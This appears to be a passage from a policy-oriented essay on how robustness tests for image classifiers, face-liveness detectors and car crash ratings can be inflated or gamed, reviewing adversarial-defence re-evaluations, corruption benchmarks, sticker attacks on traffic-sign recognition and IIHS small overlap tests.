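Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and its accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero. Its designers had considered a stronger attack over more of the random settings but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held.

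Croce and Hein re-tested a large set of models in 2020 and found that such errors varied widely between models. In their biggest group, 25 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, the median model lost about four points, but nine lost more than ten. The two models with the highest published scores, 68.7 and 66.9 per cent, fell to 36.45 and 26.93, which moved them from first and second place to 17th and 22nd. In the worked model, this corresponds to gaming that varies between suppliers, which a regulator can't correct by raising the pass mark.

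Almost nobody tested a new defence with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all 13 of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field, but it does show that a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks needed only well-known tools, and the developers of all but one defence agreed that the attacks worked.

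One of the 13 was a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the model's internal scores change. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually sensitive to noise or unusually confident, and the detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of them. Tramèr and colleagues made attacked images that produced internal scores similar to those of an ordinary image from another class. The detection rate dropped to 17 per cent or less, and to zero after a further refinement. The detector had learned to recognise traits of existing attacks.

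Another of the 13, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 50 per cent for a version with adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16 per cent with a tailored attack. Croce and Hein had also tested a version with a reported score of 52.4 per cent, which AutoAttack's four fixed attacks reduced to 18.5 per cent. This standard test exposed most of the inflation but still overstated the defence's robustness.

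Like much later work, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) treats AutoAttack's variety of attacks as a safeguard against masking. That assumption is reasonable for the paper's own defence, a form of adversarial training, but riskier for unfamiliar designs. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence. A regulator who wants the same test for every supplier therefore has to give up some ability to detect masking, or employ people who can design attacks.

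### Re-tests since 2025

Those results are six or more years old, and the leading models are now different. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, published from 2018 to 2024, and treats the leaderboard as a source of adversarially trained models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) judges that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on clean images. The later attacks on two of RobustBench's high-scoring models lowered their scores by only about two and seven points. Errors of that size matter near a pass mark, but they are far smaller than the collapses of 2018 to 2020.

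Nobody appears to have published a re-test of the current leaders as broad as Croce and Hein's. *Auto-ART* (2026) comes closest. It tested ten leading models taken from RobustBench's list in March 2026 and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across different norms. This gap comes from changing the threat model, so it doesn't mean the scores under the original threat model were inflated.

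The older pattern has continued in another family of defences, which clean an image before the model classifies it. Many use diffusion models, which generate images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations that challenged their original scores, one of which measured robust accuracy at 45.83 per cent. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises a study of a related defence for testing an improved version only against the attack that had broken the previous one.

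Simpler cleaning methods do worse. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two of them on AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0 per cent against an attacker who didn't know about the defence to 8.3 per cent against an adaptive attack. With added noise, it fell from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent. The test used only 60 pages, so the lower figures are rough, but the drops are too large to be chance. If a camera supplier's score depends on a cleaning step, an authority has good reason to ask for an adaptive attack on that step before accepting the score.

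### Training on lookalikes

A developer can raise a corruption score without masking gradients, because corruptions such as fog and blur involve no search for adversarial inputs. One way is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. Researchers conventionally leave the test's own corruptions out of training, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this may not be enough to ensure that a higher score reflects a matching gain in robustness.

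Researchers trained several models without any blurred images and then tested them on motion blur. Those trained on overlaid copies of the same photograph, shifted or distorted, did much better than an ordinary model, apparently because overlaid copies look blurred. Models trained on colour changes showed no such gain. A developer could therefore prepare a model for the test without breaking the convention against training on it.

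To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network that had trained on ordinary images. For an alteration t, they calculated the average change it causes in the network's last hidden layer,

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) is that layer's output for image x. They defined the distance between a training method and a corruption as the gap between the corruption's average f and the f of the closest alteration in a large sample from the training method. Taking the closest alteration makes sense because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a model on a mixture of blur and impulse noise, its errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was noise.

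They then compared 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, training methods closer to the corruption tended to produce fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, and so was fog for one published method, AutoAugment. The measure may therefore be less reliable for fog, the condition in the invented camera rule.

### ImageNet-C-bar

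Mintun and colleagues also built ImageNet-C-bar, which is in effect an audit test for ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the picture, and adjusted them so that people could still recognise the objects. They combined these into many candidate sets and kept only those on which an ordinary model made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. From those sets they selected the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this selection method before testing any of the specialised training methods, so they did not choose corruptions to make particular methods look bad.

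An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 58.1 per cent on ImageNet-C and 57.7 per cent on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced the error to 49.3 per cent on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6 per cent on ImageNet-C-bar, so about an eighth of its gain carried over to the new set. The table shows this calculation for all the methods tested, with gains as percentage points of error removed.

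| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| ANT (noise that a second network learns to make harmful) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| DeepAugment (pictures distorted by a damaged network) | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
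| AugMix (random mixtures of simple alterations) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AutoAugment (alterations selected for clean accuracy) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix does more than four points better on the new set. Even AutoAugment, which was designed to improve clean accuracy, beats Patch Gaussian there. Training on broader mixtures of alterations generally carried over to the new set better than training on noise alone. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the ANT and DeepAugment models came from other researchers who used different training settings.

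An eighth may be too high for Patch Gaussian. About three-quarters of its gain on the new set came from one corruption, which scatters dark pixels over the picture much as impulse noise scatters bright ones. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may have failed for that corruption. Patch Gaussian's average gain on the other nine corruptions was about 0.3 points.

To check whether the new set was harder for all robust models, Mintun and colleagues tested five models that don't owe their robustness mainly to augmentation. Three had error rates two to three points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one had almost the same rate on both, and one had a rate about a point higher. Since these models didn't consistently do worse on the new set, the best explanation for the other models' drop is that the new set doesn't resemble their training images.

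Training for a benchmark can also make a model less robust to corruptions the benchmark leaves out. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, looked for corruptions against which training on any of ImageNet-C's 15 gave no protection, and found two. One paints over the edges of the image and the other covers a random square. They tested four models known for good results on ImageNet-C against both. Three of them, based on Stylized-ImageNet, ANT and DeepAugment, did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. On covered squares, the ordinary model's error was 63 per cent of AlexNet's, and theirs was between 69 and 72 per cent. The fourth, AugMix, did no worse than the ordinary model on either corruption. A camera supplier who trained a system for noise and blur could likewise raise its certified score while making it cope less well with mud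 on the lens.

### Whether artificial damage predicts real damage

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are still artificial, and a regulator cares about real weather. Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), tested models on photographs that differ from the training images for natural reasons. They found that data augmentation and similar methods did little for natural robustness, and questioned how well results on artificial corruptions predict it. More training data and better accuracy on ordinary images helped more. If they are right, the fog score in the camera rule was only weakly related to road performance even before suppliers had a reason to raise it.

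In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 63.9 per cent on the renditions, and training with DeepAugment and AugMix together cut it to 53.2 per cent.

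Hendrycks and colleagues also found that models trained on North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, whatever augmentation the researchers used. No method helped much more on clothing photographs with unfamiliar angles, sizes and zoom than it did on ordinary images. They accept that no method improved robustness everywhere, but they still call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong. Their photographs of real blur correspond to only a few of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and they had no comparable photographs of fog, snow or sensor noise. Hendrycks also helped create ImageNet-C, although the blurry photographs were a fair test that the benchmark could have failed.

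Mintun and colleagues suggest that both groups may be right about the images they used. Robustness to an artificial corruption should carry over to the real condition if a network processes the two similarly, and not otherwise. They did not test this on real photographs, so it remains a hypothesis. A regulator could still act on it by measuring how closely the fog program resembles footage from foggy roads before writing the program into a standard. If the hypothesis is right, the correlation between fog scores and road performance can also vary with the training method, so a supplier could weaken that correlation by choosing a method that suits the fog program but not real fog.

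### Tests that survived heavy use

The best evidence against pessimism comes from ordinary image recognition. Researchers spent most of a decade comparing models on the same ImageNet validation images, so they could easily have fitted their designs to those images by accident. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models, but the models that did better on the old images nearly always did better on the new ones.

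The drop may not reflect overfitting. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, later researchers found statistical biases in how Recht's team selected the new images, and estimated that correcting for them reduces the drop to 3.6 points. A stable ranking also fits this explanation, because harder images would lower every model's score similarly.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Competitors can submit many times and see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses a part that stays hidden. If repeated submissions had led to much overfitting, the leaders on the visible part would have scored much lower on the hidden part. In most contests their scores dropped very little. Some of these competitors were trying to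 win money, so the result includes people with a financial incentive to raise their scores.

The ImageNetV2 and Kaggle studies both tested what happens when developers reuse a sample of examples and then face new ones of the same kind. ImageNetV2 is therefore closer to the parallel form in the school study, on which scores also held up, than to an audit test. The two studies are good evidence that a large image set can keep ranking models correctly through years of use, but much weaker evidence about a test whose disturbances are few and public.

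### Fifteen corruptions and fifty thousand images

For robustness, the relevant sample size in ImageNet-C is the number of corruptions, even though the benchmark applies them to 50,000 photographs. Mintun and colleagues compare augmentation to an extra learning problem in which the training alterations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. By that count, ImageNet-C has only 15 test items, and many augmentation methods have about ten basic training items.

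Because the score averages over so few corruptions, a developer can raise it much more by targeting one corruption than by correcting the model's answer on one photograph. Removing 30 points of error on one corruption adds two points to an average over 15, and 7.5 points under a rule with four disturbances, while correcting one photograph adds only 0.002 percentage points to an average over 50,000. The developer also knows the name of each corruption and can generate unlimited practice examples of it, whereas a fix for one photograph has no other use.

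The 15 corruptions aren't fully separate either. Laugros and colleagues trained models on each one and found that protection against one kind of noise largely carried over to the others, and that the blurs overlapped in a similar way. The four robust models they examined had improved much more on the noises, blurs and pixelation than on the remaining seven corruptions. A developer who protects a model against one kind of noise can therefore raise its score on all three noise corruptions.

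A small list of corruptions also makes it hard to know how robust a model is to disturbances in general. AugMix's gain on the ten corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar averaged 5.3 points, but it ranged from 25 points on one corruption to slightly below zero on two others. If the ten were a random sample of all possible image corruptions, the margin of error on that average would be almost six points either way. Retraining the same model typically changed its error on the set by only about 0.2 points, so a laboratory that reported only the variation between runs would make the score look like a far more precise measure of general robustness than it is. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions for a final test, just as researchers hold back test images.

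### What was at stake for the developers

These studies probably understate how much scores would be inflated under the camera rule. A high place on a research leaderboard can help get a paper accepted, but it doesn't decide whether a company may sell a product. Most research developers also seem to have respected the convention against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, and the inflation in these studies came from weak tests and accidental resemblance. A supplier that can't sell its cameras without a score of 95 has a reason to seek both deliberately. However, it also has a reason to make its cameras robust that a researcher lacks, because it can face lawsuits and recalls if they miss pedestrians.

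The re-tests also depended on access to code or models. All 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had source code that was public or available on request. Croce and Hein used released models, asked for copies or retrained models from published code, but several research groups did not reply or could not supply a model. Commercial suppliers usually keep their models secret, so unless the law gives an authority access, a masked gradient in a certified camera could go unnoticed for much longer than it did in research.

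## Attackers who move outside the certified test

A supplier can give the authority full access to its model, report a correct score and still sell a camera that is easy to fool. Every robustness test covers a stated set of changes to the input, and an attacker has no reason to use only those. An attacker who learns that one kind of attack fails will look for another, whereas fog doesn't become more common when cameras handle it badly. The score can therefore stay accurate while becoming a worse guide to the attacks a system will face.

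### What a certified radius covers

The earlier example of randomised smoothing gave a certified l_2 radius of about 0.64, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. In the camera's image it covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every colour value there by 0.5. That is 7,500 values, so the altered image lies at a distance of

√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43.3

from the original, nearly 68 times the certified radius.

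More noise would allow a larger radius, but the radius is limited to about four times the noise's standard deviation. Covering the sticker would therefore require a standard deviation above ten, on a scale where black and white are one apart, and noise that strong would hide the picture.

A sticker that changes the image by more than the certified radius may still fail to fool the camera. Yan and Yin reproduce a theorem showing that, for any change larger than the radius, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer, but the classifier in the car may be a different one. The certificate therefore doesn't settle whether the sticker would work, and the supplier would have to test the camera with stickers to find out.

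### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because a model can certify a wrong label, including one that an attacker has already caused. Their extreme example is a useless classifier that certifies every image because it gives them all the same label with a vote share of 75 per cent.

Certificates can help attackers who see them by showing where a search would be pointless, so Cullen and colleagues want to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A regulator could still publish a model's overall certified accuracy, which reveals far less than a certificate for each image.

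Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defended certificates in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, two years before this critique appeared. They accept that real attackers need not respect an ℓp limit, but they consider resistance to small changes within that limit a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses. A proof also needs an exact definition of which images count as similar, and nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks. Researchers have extended the ℓp approach to some other changes, such as rotations up to a set angle.

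Their paper also contains a partial answer to the problem of certified wrong answers. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the model certifies the image it receives to a radius of 0.64. The original image must lie inside that radius, so the model would have given it the same label and the attack has changed nothing. If the attacker can move the image by 2, the original may lie outside the radius, and the model may have certified the label the attacker wanted. Cullen and colleagues accept that the first attack fails. The two papers agree on most of the mathematics and differ mainly on how much a guarantee against limited attackers is worth in practice.

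Mangal and colleagues' most useful result for a regulator is that, apart from sampling error, the lower bound from certified accuracy holds for the whole population of images that the test set represents. This is true as long as images with different correct labels are at least twice the limit apart and no permitted change alters the correct label. Certified accuracy is therefore a sound minimum requirement against small changes, but Cullen and colleagues are right to object when developers present it as a measure of security.

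They also warn of "security theater", in which certificates make users complacent about other protections. They support this prediction with an analogy to data privacy but give no evidence that users of certified models have become complacent. The prediction is still plausible, and a legal presumption of conformity could add to the problem if the underlying standard described l_p certificates as general protection against attack.

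Certificates also burden suppliers. Mangal and colleagues report that leading tools for checking an already trained model could take five minutes per image to settle up to 80 per cent of cases, even on a small network. They therefore recommend training models to be easy to certify. A rule requiring certificates would in practice also influence how suppliers build their models.

### Attacks that developers had not trained against

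Attack-based scores have a similar limit. To measure how far protection against one attack extends to others, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack on 100 classes of ImageNet. They then tested models trained on l_∞ attacks against six other kinds, including warping, fog and snow. An algorithm adjusted the fog and snow to mislead the model. Adjusted snow caused more errors than heavy random snow even though its flakes were fainter, so a camera that passes a test with random snow may still fail in much lighter snow designed to mislead it.

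On their scale, 100 means that a model does as well against an attack as the best model trained specifically on that attack.

| l_∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score on l_∞ attacks | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

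Up to a budget of 4, training on the known attack also greatly improved the score on unseen attacks. Beyond 8, the unseen score fell while the l_∞ score stayed high. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this drop, because between budgets of 4 and 32 clean accuracy fell by about a sixth and the unseen score by a quarter. A regulator who kept raising an l_∞ pass mark could therefore improve cameras at first and later make them easier to fool in other ways. Even so, the most heavily trained model still did much better on unseen attacks than an ordinary one.

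In an expanded version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) tested models on all of ImageNet with eight attacks that developers weren't supposed to train on. They also ran a study with human viewers to check that the altered images kept their meaning. A ResNet-50 trained on l_∞ attacks kept 38.9 per cent accuracy on the usual l_∞ test but only 10.0 per cent on average across the eight attacks. The same network trained on l_2 attacks scored 34.1 per cent on the usual test and averaged 13.9 per cent across the eight. A buyer who chose between them by the usual score would have picked the model that was weaker on average against the eight attacks.

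ConvNeXt-V2-large, a bigger and newer network trained on more data, scored 0.0 on the l_∞ test and 19.2 per cent on the eight attacks. A minimum l_∞ score would have kept it off the market and allowed the ResNet-50. But across all models, Kaufmann and colleagues found that l_∞ robustness was correlated with robustness to the other attacks, so the l_∞ test gives some information about new attacks. Broader training also helped on CIFAR-10, where adding varied data augmentation to l_∞ training raised accuracy on unseen attacks from 41.4 to 47.4 per cent.

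### Published attacks on commercial cars

These experiments gave the attacker full access to the model, which few people have for a commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks made without that access. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a camera, designed the stickers using publicly available models, and drove four recent car models past the altered signs. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model.

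In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to models they weren't designed on. One of the two successes used an attack with a published transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car. The published rates therefore overstated the general level of danger and were a poor guide to which attack to worry about.

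Wang and colleagues suspect that storing detected signs in memory protects many cars from attacks that hide signs. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they passed its location, even when the researchers hid the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could store it. If there are five such moments and the attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Under the same assumptions, an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once, so it would succeed 97 per cent of the time.

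When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory in calculations on academic models, the success rates of two of the three hiding attacks fell from around 50 per cent to below 7 per cent, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory can't explain everything they saw on the road, because the car that two attacks defeated has it, and the one car without it recognised its stop sign under all six attacks.

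A robustness score for the camera's model can thus understate or overstate the robustness of the car. The average success rate also understates the risk from a capable attacker. It applies to someone who picks a car, a sign and an attack at random, but an attacker who knew these results would choose the vulnerable car and succeed every time. Wang and colleagues told the car's manufacturer and did not publish its name.

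The researchers ran each combination only three times, at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. The study is good evidence that attacks transfer unevenly between products, but weaker evidence of how often they would work across the market.

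### Liveness certificates for faces

Laboratories already certify one kind of perception system, face liveness detection, against deliberate attacks. When a customer opens a bank account by phone, software may compare a selfie with a passport photograph. Liveness detection checks that the selfie shows a living person in front of the camera. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard first published in 2017, sets out how to test systems against these attacks and report the results.

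The standard uses two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks of one type that the system accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. A buyer needs both, because a system can do well on the first by rejecting nearly everyone and on the second by accepting nearly everyone.

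Laboratories calculate the attack error rate separately for each type of fake. If a system accepts none of 150 photographs, none of 150 screen videos and 15 of 150 masks, its average error rate is 3.3 per cent but its worst is 10 per cent. The worst figure matters more, because an attacker can choose to use a mask. Even if a system makes no errors in 150 attempts, its true error rate could still be about 2 per cent.

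ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not set a pass mark. Certification schemes and laboratories set their own, and they usually sort attacks into levels by the time, money and skill needed to make the fake. The lowest level includes printed photographs and videos on ordinary screens, while higher levels include more elaborate masks. A certificate for a higher level means that the system resisted fakes that were harder to make, but the tests at every level use only fakes presented to a camera.

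### Video that never passes the camera

In an injection attack, false video enters the system after the camera, at a point that Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* places between data capture and signal processing. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so its error rates don't include injected video. A system can have a correctly measured attack error rate of zero and still accept an injected video of a stranger's face. A detector that has learned to spot screen glare or the edge of a sheet of paper will find neither in the injected video.

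Kévin Carta, a director at the company CLR Labs, told a meeting of biometrics specialists in 2024 that the best liveness systems easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, and that this motivates attackers to bypass the camera. Such injection attacks are the adversarial form of Goodhart's problem, in which the fraudster rather than the supplier responds to the test. Carta explains why fraud might shift, but doesn't measure whether it has. That would require counts of both kinds of attack on the same services before and after certification. Figures from companies that sell injection detection are a poor substitute, since those companies gain from alarming numbers. Even if injection attacks were shown to have risen, the cause might be that software for generating convincing faces has become much cheaper.

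The European standards body CEN responded with a separate test, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which it approved in October 2024, seven years after the first edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to CEN, the document defines injection attacks, describes how they arise when people enrol or verify their identity, and gives guidance on detecting them and planning tests of detection systems. Its catalogue entry doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation, so compliance doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

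CEN initially limited the specification's validity to three years and planned to ask its members after two whether it should become a full European Standard, which puts that decision in late 2026. Slovakia's standards office is taking comments until November 2026, according to its *Biometric data injection attack detection* (ÚNMS SR, 2025).

A document from the Austrian Standards Institute already revises the 2024 text. Under the revision, laboratories also review attempts by genuine users, so a system can't pass by rejecting everyone. They don't test presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC 30107 series still covers, so a buyer who wants protection against both kinds of attack has to ask for both sets of results.

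The revised document leaves out attacks at other points in the system, which could include tampering with the stored photograph. It also doesn't cover how well a supplier has implemented cryptographic protections. A cryptographic signature from the phone's camera is one of the more direct ways to show that a video is real, but a system could pass both tests with a badly built signature check. An attacker who found the flaw could make injected video look as if it came from the camera.

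## Crash and automatic braking tests: cars designed to known scenarios

People who want to regulate AI by testing it often cite car crash tests. Carmakers know these tests in advance and design their cars to do well in them, as camera suppliers would under the invented rule. However, a roadside tree doesn't adapt to safer cars the way a fraudster adapts to a liveness check. Researchers can compare the test results with decades of death records, which makes this the best-documented case of a safety score that became a target.

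### How a car earns a crash rating

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by car insurers, can't keep a car off the market, but it publishes ratings and gives awards to the best models. IIHS's *About our tests* says that it buys its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would. In its small overlap test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer 25 per cent of its front. A dummy the size of an average man sits at the wheel.

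Engineers measure how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space around the dummy, and sensors in the dummy record the forces on its head, chest and legs. The engineers also study how the dummy moved, using film and greasepaint that marks where its head or knees touched the car. A near miss counts against the car because a slightly taller driver might have hit the dashboard. Counting near misses makes it harder to earn a high rating by protecting only people of exactly the dummy's size. The overall rating is good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

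Carmakers design to the test because buyers read the ratings. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, interviewed managers and sales staff at 206 American dealerships shortly after the Volvo S60 earned a good rating. At the dealerships that supplied sales figures, S60 sales rose by 41 per cent from the week before the announcement to the week after. But the week before was unusually slow. Compared with the second week before the announcement, the rise was only about 16 per cent. Sales of all Volvos fell by about 10 per cent over that same period, so the rating probably helped.

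### The small overlap test of 2012

IIHS had run an easier frontal test since 1995, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier that gives way. Most of the first cars tested did badly in this moderate overlap test, but by 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating. Drivers of cars with good ratings still died in frontal crashes, and about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only a front corner. The parts that absorb most of the energy in a crash sit in the middle half of a car's front. When a corner hits a tree, the force bypasses them and can drive the wheel back into the footwell.

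The first small overlap results covered 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good and the Infiniti G acceptable. The Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ and Volkswagen CC were rated marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS, Lexus ES 350 and Audi A4 were rated poor.

The new test worked much like the audit test in the school studies, since most carmakers had had little reason to prepare for it. The cars did protect people in the crash the older test simulated, but a good rating on that test was weak evidence that they would do so in a slightly different crash.

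Carmakers responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that 13 of them had already redesigned models to do better. Some reinforced the space around the driver, some added fender structures that absorb energy, and some added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways away from it. Heavy reinforcement could also increase the risk of injury, because it makes a car slow down more abruptly. In three cases the dummy's injury risk rose because the belts and airbags had not been adapted to the change, which could not have been detected by measuring only damage to the structure.

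There is limited evidence that such changes also help in other corner crashes. In *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test*, one vehicle did best in every crash configuration the researchers tried. They took this as confirmation that improvements for one small overlap test would carry over to others, although a single vehicle is weak evidence.

### The other side of the car

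By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. All of the ratings came from driver-side crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings.

| Vehicle | Provisional passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
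| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion, although the two sides looked alike |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door's hinge pillar tore off |
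| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion, although the two sides looked alike |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, and results vary from one crash to the next, which could account for the small gaps in the Tucson and CR-V. Both effects are far too small to explain a gap of 13 inches. The RAV4 and Rogue had visible structural differences between the two sides. The engineers saw no such differences in the Forester and CX-5, but thought they probably had stronger or thicker metal on the driver's side only. An inspection under the bumper would therefore have missed the problem in two of the four vehicles with the worst intrusion.

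The engineers also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only the driver's side. This is why the RAV4 protected its passenger in the moderate overlap test but not in the small overlap test.

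It would be unfair to call this gaming, because drivers of the redesigned cars were safer, every car has a driver while many have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to improve the driver's side first if that let them change more models quickly. The carmakers' behavior better fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which effort goes to the measured task. In *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*, Mazda responded that the CX-5 still held the institute's top award, which was true because the award didn't yet depend on the passenger's side.

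IIHS normally tests only a vehicle's best-selling body style. For the 2015 Ford F-150 pickup, that was the crew cab, which has four full doors and earned a good rating. After people questioned whether the extended cab could match it, IIHS tested that too, and the cab collapsed around the dummy. IIHS (2015) rated the extended cab's structure poor and the truck marginal overall. Ford had added parts to the front frame of the crew cab but not the extended cab, a body style that made up 43 per cent of recent pickups in an insurance industry database. Ford added similar parts to the extended cab for the next model year, and it then earned a good rating, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford F-150 tops latest pickup truck crash tests*.

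### What carmakers did once someone rated the passenger's side

IIHS began official passenger-side ratings in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award. IIHS's *On the right side* (2017) reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, one was acceptable, and the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat were marginal. None had a marginal or poor structure. These were different models from the SUVs, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure improvement exactly. But many of the cars had new passenger airbags that looked designed for the test, which suggests that some carmakers had started work when IIHS said it was considering a passenger-side test.

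Progress was uneven at first. In a round of tests covered by FenderBender's *Crash tests reveal range of problems for midsize SUVs* (2018), six of eight vehicles did acceptably or better, but problems across the group included a collapsed structure and an airbag that failed to inflate. By 2023, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), nearly every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides.

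The institute couldn't crash every candidate for the award, so it let carmakers with a good driver-side rating submit film and data from their own passenger-side tests, and it audited some of them. The audits matter because a carmaker can falsify such data, as some did in Japanese safety tests.

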